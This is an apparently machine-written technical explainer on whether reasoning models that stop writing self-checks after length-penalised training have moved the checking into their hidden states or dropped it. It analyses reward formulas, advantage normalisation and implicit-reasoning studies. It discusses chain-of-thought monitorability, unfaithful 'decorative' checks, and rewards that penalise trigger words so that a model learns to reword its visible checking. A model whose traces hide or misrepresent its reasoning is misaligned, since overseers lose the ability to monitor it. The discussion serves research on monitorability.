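# When visible self-checking disappears from a model's reasoning after training: finding out whether the checking moved inside or stopped

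## Written checks and five explanations for their disappearance

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its work before it gives an answer. This written work is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In the trace, the model often goes back over work it has already done. For example, it may write "Wait, is that right?" and then repeat a calculation or try its answer in the original question. A written check is a passage that tests an earlier step or answer.

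Long traces are slow and expensive, so developers often train a reasoning model further to shorten them. Zhu and Li (2025) survey methods for doing this in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, and complain of long and redundant reasoning even on trivial questions. The starting model is the model before this training, and the shortened model is the model after it. The shortened model may write fewer checks than the starting model, or none, and still get as many answers right, which leaves open what happened to the checking.

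A monitor, meaning a person or model that reads traces to detect errors or unwanted behaviour, might reasonably trust a result more when a check precedes it. Whether the monitor should trust a result less without one depends on why the check is missing. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a common concern that training for brevity may make a model skip important steps, so that the trace no longer reflects how the model reached its decision. There are other possible explanations, and some of them are harmless.

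### How a model produces a trace

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It uses the question and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces both the trace and the answer, and no separate part of the program does the checking. Like any other token, "Wait" changes the probabilities of everything after it, and it makes a second look at the work likely.

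A language model passes text through a stack of layers to produce output probabilities. At each layer, the model computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, called a hidden state, which feeds the layer above. A single output token reveals very little of what the hidden states contain. *HSRM* (2026) presents a small model that grades reasoning from hidden states, based on the idea that these states may hold information about correctness that a reader of the text can only infer.

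*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason in several steps, separates explicit reasoning, which the model puts into words, from implicit reasoning, which happens entirely in the hidden states. Implicit reasoning has a depth limit because each pass goes through a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains what this means for the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through a token the model has written. A long enough chain of steps, each needing the result of the last, must therefore pass at some point through the written trace, which serves as working memory.

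An unwritten check is a test of an earlier step or answer that the model performs internally and does not state in the trace. A single pass through the layers might well be enough to repeat one subtraction, but probably not to rework a hard problem from the beginning. However, as Pan and colleagues point out, every extra token gives the model another pass through all its layers, whatever the token means. An unwritten check could therefore use the passes that produce sentences about something else.

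### What the training grades

Reasoning models are usually trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such recipe in detail. Its reward for mathematics problems depends on whether the final answer matches the known answer and whether the reasoning is between the designated tags, but not on the content of the reasoning.

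For each question the recipe samples a group of 16 attempts and compares them with one another. If attempt *i* earns reward *rᵢ*, its score, called the advantage, is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Ignoring the formatting reward, suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the full text of each right attempt, including the trace. A written check in a right attempt gets the same +1.7 whether it caught an error, confirmed a correct step or had no effect. A right attempt without a check also gets +1.7.

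Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* that training that rewards correct answers does not reward the model for making those answers depend on the trace. Training for brevity often adds a length penalty, which reduces the reward for longer responses.

### One solution, with and without a check

Take a school problem. A farm has 20 animals, all of them goats or hens, with 56 legs between them. How many are goats? A starting model might write this trace:

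> Let g be the number of goats, so there are 20 − g hens. Counting legs, 4g + 2(20 − g) = 56. That gives 2g + 40 = 56, so 2g = 16 and g = 8. Wait, let me check. 8 goats have 32 legs and 12 hens have 24, and 32 + 24 = 56. Good, so 8 goats.

A shortened model might write this one:

> Let g be the number of goats, so there are 20 − g hens. Counting legs, 4g + 2(20 − g) = 56. That gives 2g + 40 = 56, so 2g = 16 and g = 8.

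A revision marker is a word or phrase that often opens a written check, such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually". The marker is separate from the check. If we deleted "Wait, let me check" from the longer trace, the sum that follows would still test the answer. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction in its rules for the people who labelled traces. Once a passage of verification has begun, every paragraph in it counts as verification, even if the later ones contain no "checking" words.

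The check in the longer trace tests the answer against the conditions of the problem. The model could instead have recomputed a step: 56 − 40 is 16, and half of 16 is 8. Or it could have solved the problem again by another route. If all 20 animals were goats, there would be 80 legs, 24 too many. Replacing a goat with a hen removes 2 legs, so there are 12 hens and 8 goats.

These checks catch different mistakes. Suppose the model had forgotten to subtract the goats from the 20 animals when counting hens, and had written 4g + 2 × 20 = 56, which gives g = 4. Recomputing the arithmetic finds nothing wrong, because 56 − 40 is 16 and a quarter of 16 is 4. Testing the answer against the conditions exposes the error, since 4 goats and 16 hens have only 48 legs. The second route also exposes it, by arriving at 8. Substitution can miss errors too. If a question asks for the smallest number with some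 property, putting the answer back in shows that the number has the property, but not that it is the smallest. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) lists further tests against a problem's conditions, including whether the answer has the right unit and whether the calculation used every stated item, such as a coupon or a tax.

Researchers define checking differently. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates a "recheck", which tests an existing result, from a "rethink", which brings in a new strategy. Solving the problem again by a second method looks more like a rethink. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counts everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. This includes a second solution but excludes a step that the model recomputes halfway through its first attempt. So "reflection" can fall under one definition without falling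 under the other.

### Five explanations

The checking may have moved inside the model. In the goat problem, the shortened model would compare 32 + 24 with 56 in its hidden states, and a mismatch would lead it to a different answer. Liu and colleagues use the term "internalised reasoning" for the broader case in which a model reaches an answer using computation behind its trace that the words don't express. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes hidden states that encode whether two results are consistent, which is one form an unwritten check might take. This explanation requires the model to test something, so hidden states that only register a familiar type of problem would not count as a check.

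The checking may also have stopped. In that case, the shortened model writes g = 8 and finishes, and it would also have finished if it had written g = 4 by mistake. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) identifies the suppression of reflection as one way that methods for controlling length can hurt accuracy.

The checks may still be in the text but worded differently. A search for "wait" will miss a check such as "That makes 32 + 24 = 56 legs". Vocabulary also varies between models. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" where others use "wait".

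The model may also rarely need a check because its first attempts have improved. Where the starting model wrote 4g + 2 × 20 and then caught the slip, the shortened model writes the right equation straight away. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) offers a hypothesis about how training could do this, which is that a model trained on mistakes together with their corrections may learn to avoid the same errors on its first pass. A related proposal in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) is harder to classify. It attributes shorter traces to the model getting better at recognising when a solution is likely to be wrong, which lets it skip redundant checks. If that recognition happens in the hidden states, it looks like an unwritten check that controls when a written one appears.

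Finally, the written checks may never have affected the answer. In that case, the starting model's answer was fixed at 8 before the words "let me check", and it would have been 8 whatever sum came next. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call steps with minimal causal effect on the answer "decorative". In their illustration, they alter earlier numbers in a trace, and the model gives the wrong answer even though a later self-verification step is correct.

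A check that finds no error is easy to confuse with a decorative check, which would leave the answer unchanged whatever its result. Long and colleagues call a check "corrective" if it leads to a correction and "confirmatory" if it only confirms the earlier result. A confirmatory check can still matter, because a different result might have changed the answer.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same model. Its first attempt may now be right nearly every time on easy arithmetic, while on competition geometry it may have stopped checking. The explanations can also overlap on a single problem, because the claim that checks were decorative concerns the starting model and the other four concern the model after training. For example, the starting model may always have tested its answer internally and written a check that only repeated the result. In that case, training removed the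 repetition but did not move the checking inside. Distinguishing this from a case where training did move it inside requires looking at the hidden states of both models.

### Why equal accuracy cannot decide

It is tempting to reason that if the shortened model gets as many answers right as the starting model, it must still be checking somehow. A little algebra shows why this fails. Let *e* be the share of problems on which the first attempt is wrong, and *r* the share of those errors that a check, written or unwritten, repairs. If checks never spoil a right answer, accuracy is

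*A* = (1 − *e*) + *e* × *r*.

Very different values of *e* and *r* give the same *A*. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Starting model: first attempts wrong, share repaired | Shortened model: first attempts wrong, share repaired | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking moved inside | 20%, half | 20%, half | 90%, 90% |
| Checking stopped (easy problems) | 2%, half | 2%, none | 99%, 98% |
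| Checks in other words | 20%, half | 20%, half | 90%, 90% |
| First attempt improved | 20%, half | 10%, none | 90%, 90% |
| Checks were decorative | 10%, none | 10%, none | 90%, 90% |

The score falls only in the case where checking stopped, and only by one percentage point, or five questions in a test of 500. Chance variation between runs could easily hide a drop that small. Harder problems would make a better test, because first attempts fail more often and the loss of checking would show plainly.

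Pan and colleagues argue more generally that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts, so a right answer is weak evidence about the process behind it. Yet Zhu and Li find that accuracy and the number of tokens are the two primary measures for judging methods that shorten traces. Another measure in their survey, "outcome efficiency", is the fraction of a response's tokens that the model uses to reach the correct answer for the first time. A model that leaves out verification after a correct answer scores higher on this measure, whatever the reason for the omission.

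Two models can be equally accurate even if only one of them repairs its mistakes. In the invented case of the improved first attempt, both models score 90%, but the starting model repairs half of its wrong first attempts and the shortened model repairs none. If both models had to finish a solution that already contained someone else's mistake, the shortened model's better first attempts would not help it.

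## What the training rewarded, and whether unwritten checking could earn it

The training recipe can narrow down what happened to the checks, which can't be determined from accuracy before and after training. Anyone who has the reward formula can work out how much a written check reduced the reward, on which problems its benefit outweighed that reduction, and whether rewording the check would have earned more reward than dropping it.

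Most recipes keep a reward for the correct answer and add a term for length. As *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) explains, some compare each response's length with a fixed threshold, while others compare it with the lengths of the model's other responses to the same question.

### Four ways of charging for length

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise length only when the answer is correct. Their reward is

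*R* = *c* × (1 − α × σ(*z*)),

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standardised length *z* is the response's length minus the mean length of the correct responses to that question, divided by their standard deviation. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A correct response always earns more than a wrong one, however long it is. Standardising by question also means that a long solution to a hard problem does not compete with a short solution to an easy one. With α = 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to MATH, a set of competition-style problems, fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%.

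*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a blunter method. It sets a token limit during training and gives zero reward to any response that has not reached its answer by then. Checking is not penalised unless it pushes the answer past the limit, in which case the response earns nothing. The limit tightens over several rounds of training, so a check that fits in one round may lose the whole reward in the next. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, this method halved the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces with a 2% drop in performance.

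Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt and reward the model for hitting it:

*R* = *c* − α × |target − length|.

They set α to 0.0003 and drew targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens. Adding a 100-token check to a response already at its target lowers the reward by 0.03. If the response would otherwise fall 100 tokens short, the same check raises the reward by 0.03, as would 100 tokens of padding. A check that survives this training under a long target may therefore be there only to fill space. A second version of the reward sets a maximum length instead. It gives a correct answer 0.5 if the response is exactly at the maximum and 0.8 if it finishes 1,000 tokens early, and it gives an incorrect answer nothing. Developers have used these rewards on their own models. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact target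 followed by about 100 with the maximum.

The recipe for Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares each response with the others in its group. It computes

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest),

and adds λ, usually multiplied by a weight, to the reward of a correct response. The shortest correct response can gain 0.5 and the longest can lose 0.5. A wrong response never gains from being short, but loses reward if it is longer than the midpoint between the shortest and the longest. Every group has a longest member, so the pressure does not fade as traces shrink. If all the responses have between 500 and 520 tokens, a 20-token check costs the same full point that separated 500 tokens from 5,000 earlier in training.

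A length penalty on wrong answers matters on problems the model rarely solves, because it makes a long failed attempt earn less reward than a short one, regardless of any checks it contains. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) says Arora and Zanette's method is more accurate than Kimi's because it shortens only correct responses.

### What a written check has to earn

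Arora and Zanette's formula lets us calculate how much reward a model loses when checking makes a correct response longer. At α = 0.4, the strongest penalty they tried, a correct response one standard deviation shorter than average earns 1 − 0.4 × 0.27, or about 0.89, while one a standard deviation longer earns 1 − 0.4 × 0.73, or about 0.71.

Suppose written checks account for the whole difference in length. If the model is right with probability *p* when it does not check and *q* when it does, its average reward is 0.89*p* without checks and 0.71*q* with them. Checking raises the average reward only if *q* is more than 1.26 times *p*. A model that is right 50% of the time without checks must be right more than 63% of the time with them. At 95%, it would need to exceed 120%, so checking cannot raise its reward.

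| α | Reward when one standard deviation shorter | Reward when one standard deviation longer | Accuracy that checking must reach, starting from 50% | Starting accuracy above which checking cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.987 | 0.963 | 51.2% | 97.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.973 | 0.927 | 52.5% | 95.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.946 | 0.854 | 55.4% | 90.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.892 | 0.708 | 63.1% | 79.3% |

The same condition sets the share of errors that checking must repair. At α = 0.4, checking must repair about a quarter of the errors if half the first attempts are wrong, and about 60% if 30% are wrong. If only 20% are wrong, even a perfect check loses reward.

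So this penalty should remove checks from easy problems first, and the lengths that Arora and Zanette report fit that prediction. Compared with the same training at α = 0, training at α = 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, but by only 22% on the harder AIME problems. The model may have dropped checks where they helped too little to offset the length penalty, or it may have shortened its explanations. Token counts alone can't distinguish the two.

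The calculation holds the group's mean and spread fixed, but both change during training. When the lengths of correct responses have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, a 100-token check moves *z* by only 0.1. Near the mean, at α = 0.4, the check then raises expected reward if it multiplies accuracy by more than about 1.01. Once the standard deviation has shrunk to 100 tokens, the same check must multiply accuracy by more than about 1.13. A check can therefore begin to lower expected reward partway through training even though it catches as many errors as before.

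Arora and Zanette also prove that, in an idealised setting, maximising a reward of this form does not reduce accuracy. Their proof assumes a model that can assign any probabilities to a fixed list of responses, including a correct one for every question. Such a model would maximise the reward by always giving the shortest correct response. It would make no errors for checking to catch, so the theorem gives no reason to think that checking has moved inside.

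Accuracy can even rise as traces shorten. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained models with several length penalties at different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. One 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while a version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. As responses got longer, the model's most common answer to a question was right more often, but its individual answers varied more. Shortening long traces could therefore reduce this variation enough to keep accuracy from falling, even if the model lost some useful checks.

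### When normalisation cancels the penalty's strength

A small α might suggest a gentle recipe, but the training algorithm can undo that. The DeepSeek-R1 recipe divides each attempt's score by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, a step called advantage normalisation. The algorithm that does this is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. Arora and Zanette worked out what happens when every response in a group is correct. The rewards then lie between 1 − α and 1. If they spread evenly over that range, their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest response has a reward of about 1, so its advantage is

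(1 − (1 − α/2)) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73.

The α cancels, so lowering it from 0.4 to 0.05 makes no difference on a question the model always gets right. The resulting advantage equals that of a correct attempt in the earlier example, where 4 of 16 attempts were right. Being the shortest response to such a question therefore influences training as much as being correct does on a hard question.

When a group contains wrong answers, the gap between right and wrong accounts for most of the standard deviation, so the length term has much less influence. With α = 0.05 and half the group wrong, the advantages of the shortest and longest correct responses differ by only about 0.1, compared with about 3.5 when every answer is correct. Normalisation therefore concentrates the pressure to shorten responses on questions the model already answers reliably, where checking would catch the fewest errors.

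Arora and Zanette avoided the problem by leaving out the division. When they put it back, length fell quickly and accuracy fell sharply with it. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* reports a similar failure with a different penalty. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 2.7 points of accuracy under GRPO but gained 5.8 under the algorithm that Arora and Zanette used.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied these collapses in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 1,200 steps under different rewards. The model began at 88.8% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with responses of 5,553 tokens. Whenever the reward for wrong answers also depended on length, accuracy ended between 61% and 67%, even when that length term had a weight of only 0.01. When only correct answers had a length term, one run ended at 84.4%, but another that differed only in its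 random seed ended at 59.6%, with responses of 591 tokens.

Lee and colleagues explain the collapse by saying that advantages diverge as the lengths in a group converge. That cannot be quite right, because a standardised score in a group of 16 can never exceed √15, or about 3.9. The collapse more likely happens because normalisation gives tiny differences in length as much influence as large ones. Two runs applied the length term only to correct answers. The one that did not collapse had 87.8% accuracy and 2,571 tokens at step 1,000. The other had the same accuracy and 2,778 tokens at step 400, but its accuracy fell to 80.6% within 200 more steps. At those two points, both models would have looked like successes, with half the text and nearly all the accuracy. An investigator should therefore ask for the whole training curve as well as the final scores.

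### Charging for the words themselves

The penalties so far make checks expensive only because checks take up tokens. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* also charges for reflection. Its method, called ARLCP, searches each response for thirteen trigger words and phrases, including "wait", "hmm", "verify", "check", "but" and "however". The reward is

*R* = *c* × (1 − α₁ × σ(*z* for trigger words) − α₂ × σ(*z* for length)).

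The two weights always add up to 0.2. The weight on trigger words, α₁, is 0.05 for a response with up to 40 of them, 0.1 for one with 41 to 80, and 0.15 for one with more than 80. So the penalty on trigger words is heaviest in responses that contain many of them, which tend to be responses to hard problems.

This reward can directly train a model to reword its responses. A correct response of exactly average length in the middle band earns 0.923 if its number of trigger words is one standard deviation below average, and 0.877 if it is one standard deviation above. The response with fewer trigger words could contain every check that the other does, but leave out phrases such as "let me check". A "but" that has nothing to do with checking lowers the reward as much as "wait" does.

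Across five mathematics benchmarks, ARLCP cut the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 53% and raised accuracy by 5.8 points. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 35% and 2.7 points. A version of the smaller model trained with only a light length penalty shortened its responses by 58% but gained just 1.4 points, which suggests that the penalty on trigger words helped accuracy.

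The paper's case for penalising reflection is weaker. The paper finds that wrong answers on AIME come with more trigger words than right ones, and concludes that excessive reflection leads to errors. But it also finds that models use more trigger words on harder problems, so difficulty could account for both the reflection and the errors.

In one of the paper's worked examples, a problem about infinite sums, the starting model used 9,713 tokens and 115 trigger words, and the ARLCP model used 1,479 tokens and 8 trigger words. Both answers were correct. The shorter trace still contains "Wait, is that right?" and a later plan to double-check the steps, so on this problem training reduced the written checks without eliminating them.

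### Training on the shortest traces

Some developers shorten a model's reasoning without a length reward. They sample several solutions to each problem, keep the shortest correct one and train the model to reproduce it. Arora and Zanette tried this with eight solutions to each of 3,200 problems. This selection probably discards the most useful checks. A trace in which the model makes a mistake, notices it and fixes it will usually be longer than one in which the first attempt succeeds, so the training set will contain few successful repairs.

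In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, training on the shortest correct traces shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs by only 2%, and training it to prefer the shortest correct trace over the longest shortened them by only 5%. Other methods delete individual steps from a trace before training on it, sometimes based on an estimate of how much each step affects the answer.

### Why the reward cannot tell unwritten checking from none

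All of these recipes base the reward on the text and the final answer. Two models that write the same text and reach the same answers therefore earn the same reward, whatever their hidden states contain.

An unwritten check adds no tokens, so it can only help. Suppose α is 0.4 and a model is right 80% of the time without checking and 90% with it. With the same two lengths as before, written checking earns 0.9 × 0.71, or about 0.64, and no checking earns 0.8 × 0.89, or about 0.71. If unwritten checking repaired as many errors as written checking, it would earn 0.9 × 0.89, or about 0.80.

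Unwritten checking increases reward only by producing more correct answers, so it doesn't change the reward on problems where the model's first attempt is always right. The incentive to develop it is therefore strongest on problems where errors are still common, which tend to be the hard ones, where checking without text is most difficult.

A behaviour must also occur during training before reinforcement learning can make it more likely. A starting model will sometimes stop without writing a check, and making that more frequent is a modest change. Arora and Zanette got shorter traces after only 100 training steps. A run that short seems more likely to change how often the model stops than to build a new internal procedure, although their experiments do not test this. The starting model might already have had unwritten checks, in which case training only had to preserve them.

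They suggest that the trained model recognises when it has found the right answer and stops there. In one illustration, the original model writes more than a page about 1 + 1, while the trained model answers within a few tokens. The trained model may stop sooner because it recognises that its answer is right, or because it has learned to stop after its first answer to anything that looks easy.

The length penalty may not have caused all of the shortening. Arora and Zanette found that responses to MATH and AIME became shorter even with α = 0, which removes the penalty. They suggest that this happened because the starting models had learned only by imitating another model's traces, or because the training problems were too easy. Their α = 0 run is a control model, meaning one given the same training without the penalty. Without a control model, an investigator might blame the penalty for a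 loss of checks that the rest of the training would have caused.

### How much checking fits without text

Each forward pass (one run of the text through the model) has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a check can take in sequence. Calculations that do not depend on one another can run in parallel in the same layer.

Comparing a result with a stated target takes few sequential steps. To test 8 goats and 12 hens against the 56 legs in the question, a model can compute 8 × 4 and 12 × 2 side by side, add the results and compare the sum with 56. Solving the problem again takes a longer chain of steps. If the model starts by assuming all 20 animals are goats, it gets 80 legs, which is 24 too many, so 12 of the animals must be hens and the other 8 goats.

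Checking a derivation that is already on the page is easier than repeating it. Each line can be checked against the lines before it, so a model could test every line at once. But training that shortens a trace may remove both the written check and the intermediate results that an unwritten check would need. The conditions in the question remain, so the easiest check to do without writing is probably to compare the answer with a target stated there. Some questions, such as how many ways there are to seat eight guests, give no such target.

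Shorter traces also give a model fewer forward passes in which to do unwritten work, and a length penalty does not replace that lost computation. Some designs do. In *INTACT*, Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues (2026) leave a language model unchanged and train a small extra network to insert 16 vectors after the question in place of some written reasoning steps. This raised one 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.8% to 79.3% and reduced the amount of text it generated.

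### Experiments that move written steps inside

Models can learn to do without steps they used to write, at least when the training is designed for that purpose. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started with models that wrote out every step of a calculation, such as the partial products 48 and 360 for 12 × 34. They then removed the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, and continued training until the models produced the answer directly.

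With this method, GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019, multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and no written steps. The written version used about 246 tokens of working. Trained only on questions and answers, the same model scored 0% on nine-digit numbers and 29% on four-digit ones. Removing 8 tokens per pass through the training data worked better than removing 16. Arora and Zanette similarly suggest that their strongest penalty led to poorer accuracy because it shortened responses too quickly for the model to adapt.

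The method did less well on word problems and longer calculations. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 51% after the steps had been gradually removed, and 38% when trained without them. Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, scored 74%, 31% and 28%, so it lost nearly all the benefit of the steps when they were removed. On 11-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small could not internalize all the steps, and its accuracy fell as more of them were removed.

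Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, examined what a model learns when its steps disappear in this way. In their main task, the model starts with a number between 0 and *n* − 1, adds a sequence of 15, 20 or 25 numbers, and keeps only the remainder after division by *n*. This is easy if the model writes out each running total. The researchers trained small models to do so, gradually removed the totals, and repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds. They counted a run as a success if its final accuracy exceeded 95%.

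Models that saw only the inputs and the final result failed to learn the task. Models that kept their written totals succeeded, even on test sequences whose numbers had an unusual sum. Models that gradually lost their written totals often succeeded on sequences like those in training but much less often on the unusual ones. In two runs that the paper plots, accuracy on unusual sequences fell step by step as the written totals disappeared.

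The models evidently did not carry out the written procedure one step per layer, since four layers were enough for 25 additions and some runs succeeded with a single layer. For a given number of parameters, wider models did better than deeper ones. A transformer can combine many inputs in parallel instead of following the running total. Adding 25 numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs until one total remains, takes five rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues think that handling many inputs at once is harder to learn reliably, and that this may explain the failures on unusual sequences.

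The researchers also prove that the process can work perfectly for one task, deciding whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd number of ones. A simplified one-layer model first learns to write the running result, then learns to give the answer directly for every possible input as the written results disappear. The proof gives the model a fixed component that already distinguishes odd from even. In the experiments, the models had to learn the equivalent operation, and the researchers believe this is the main reason the models did worse on unusual inputs.

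These experiments make unwritten checking plausible, particularly for short checks on familiar kinds of problem. But the models in them first learned from correct written steps, which the training then removed on a schedule that gave the models time to adapt. A length penalty provides no such guidance about what to compute in place of the missing text. The removed steps were also parts of a calculation, whereas a check must detect a discrepancy and then change what the model does next. If checking did move inside the model under a length penalty, it might have become a shortcut that works on familiar problems and fails on unfamiliar ones, so an investigator should include problems unlike those in the training set.

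### Training a model to judge its own solutions

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* comes closer to training the checking ability itself. The researchers showed a model its own solutions and rewarded it only for correctly judging whether each was right. They compared it with a second copy trained in the usual way to solve problems. Across six problem-solving benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge averaged 1,152 tokens per response and 38.4% accuracy, while the copy trained to solve averaged 4,458 tokens and 38.9% accuracy. The researchers attribute the shorter traces to better recognition of likely errors.

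Some evidence supports this, since the model trained to judge also recovered more often when the researchers gave it partial solutions containing mistakes. But its ability to judge had improved only slightly more than that of the model trained to solve. When both marked solutions written by another model, the one trained to judge was right 69.5% of the time and the one trained to solve 68.8%. A difference of less than one point is a weak explanation for a fourfold difference in trace length. The results for the smallest model fit the explanation no better, because the gap in judging was about 16 points but the traces were only about a quarter shorter.

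The choice of comparison may account for part of the difference in length. Nohara and colleagues note that training in problem-solving tends to lengthen responses, so the rival may have become wordier while the model trained to judge stayed closer to its original length. The averages also combine gains and losses. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge gained on other benchmarks but scored 11.7% on the 2025 AIME, against 18.1% for its rival. None of the experiments examined hidden states, and a model that recovers from a mistake may do so by writing a check. The results show that practice in judging can go with shorter traces and better recovery, but not whether any of the checking happened without being written.

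## Measure what disappeared from the text

An investigator first has to measure how many written checks the shortened model has lost, and on which problems. This means running the starting model and the shortened model on the same problems, with the same prompts and settings, and counting the checks in each model's reasoning. The result depends heavily on what counts as a check and on what the count is divided by.

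### Three rates from the same traces

Suppose each model answers eight easy problems and two hard ones. The starting model writes 2,000 tokens with 2 checks on each easy problem, and 12,000 tokens with 12 checks on each hard one. The shortened model writes 500 tokens with no checks on each easy problem, and 6,000 tokens with 12 checks on each hard one.

| Measure | Starting model | Shortened model | Change |
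|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per response | 4.0 | 2.4 | down 40% |
| Checks per 1,000 tokens | 1.0 | 1.5 | up 50% |
| Problems with at least one check | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | down 80% |

All three rates are correct. The rate per response shows how many checks a monitor will see. The rate per 1,000 tokens shows how much of the text is checking, and it can rise just because the model has cut other text. The rate per problem matters most for later tests because it shows which problems lost their checks.

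Checking and length can change in opposite directions in practice too. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), reinforcement learning left the number of steps per trace about the same on the 2025 AIME but made each step shorter. Verification rose from 5.3% to 8.1% of steps, while steps that did not advance the solution fell from 21.4% to 14.2%. The trained model therefore probably wrote more checks in shorter traces. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), training a model to imitate example solutions lengthened its traces from 7,148 to 8,361 tokens on average, but the model backtracked (abandoned a line of work to return to an earlier point) less often.

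That paper also trained a model with reinforcement learning, and the model's average trace length hardly changed. After training, the model backtracked more than before in attempts that ended in a right answer and less in attempts that ended in a wrong one. An average over all attempts would hide much of this, so it helps to report right and wrong answers separately.

Sampling settings can change the count of self-checking words more than training does. Kou and colleagues counted "wait" in OLMo-3, a model family with many published intermediate versions. One version trained with reinforcement learning wrote the word about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.6, which favours the most probable tokens more strongly, it wrote the word 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens. At the lower temperature, 29% of its responses also hit the length limit, and a response that repeats itself until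 it is cut off can add hundreds of markers to the count. Investigators should report the rates for all responses and for finished responses alone, along with the share that the limit cut off.

### A marker is not a check

Revision markers such as "wait" are popular because a program can count them quickly, but they miss many checks. In the long trace about 1 + 1 that Arora and Zanette print, the starting model adds one apple to another, then reaches 2 again in about a dozen other ways, including blocks, a number line, fingers and Python. Only two of these checks begin with "wait". The trained model adds the numbers only once, so a count of "wait" would show a loss of two checks instead of about a dozen.

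Markers also appear where the model isn't checking anything. Kou and colleagues compared three versions of OLMo-3 on a problem that all three solved, in traces of 2,000 to 2,800 tokens. The version before reinforcement learning wrote "wait" 10 times, a version partway through wrote it 16 times, and the final version wrote it 36 times. The first used it in sentences such as "Wait, is that correct?", but the last also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates a value that was already right. A panel of annotators judged only 15 of 27 uses of the word by an earlier version to be reflective. "Wait" still followed planted errors more often than correct steps, so it is some evidence of checking, but training could remove many markers without removing any checks.

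Counting marker words is least informative after training that penalised those words directly, as in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*. Instead, an annotator, human or model, can read each passage and label whether it tests an earlier step or answer. This takes more work and introduces errors of its own, but it measures the visible checking itself.

### Where "wait" comes from

A drop in a marker word such as "wait" looks more significant if the model began using the word because it learned to check its work. Kou and colleagues traced the history of "wait" across 120 released or final models and found that the word mostly comes from training text.

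Eighteen runs applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, a model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training on solved examples. The nine base models used in these runs almost never wrote "wait" beforehand. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on MATH-500 by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the 18 runs. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4%, though its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. It used the word 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. The exception, a 4-billion-parameter model, reached 0.29 uses per 1,000 tokens, mostly in sentences that corrected its own work.

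By contrast, of 14 models that developers trained on written-out reasoning, starting from base models that didn't use the word, 13 came to use it, at a median of 3.54 times per 1,000 tokens. In OLMo-3, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 during a middle stage of training whose data included reasoning traces. These comparisons are observational, and the models differ in more than their exposure to the word, but the pattern is consistent across several model families.

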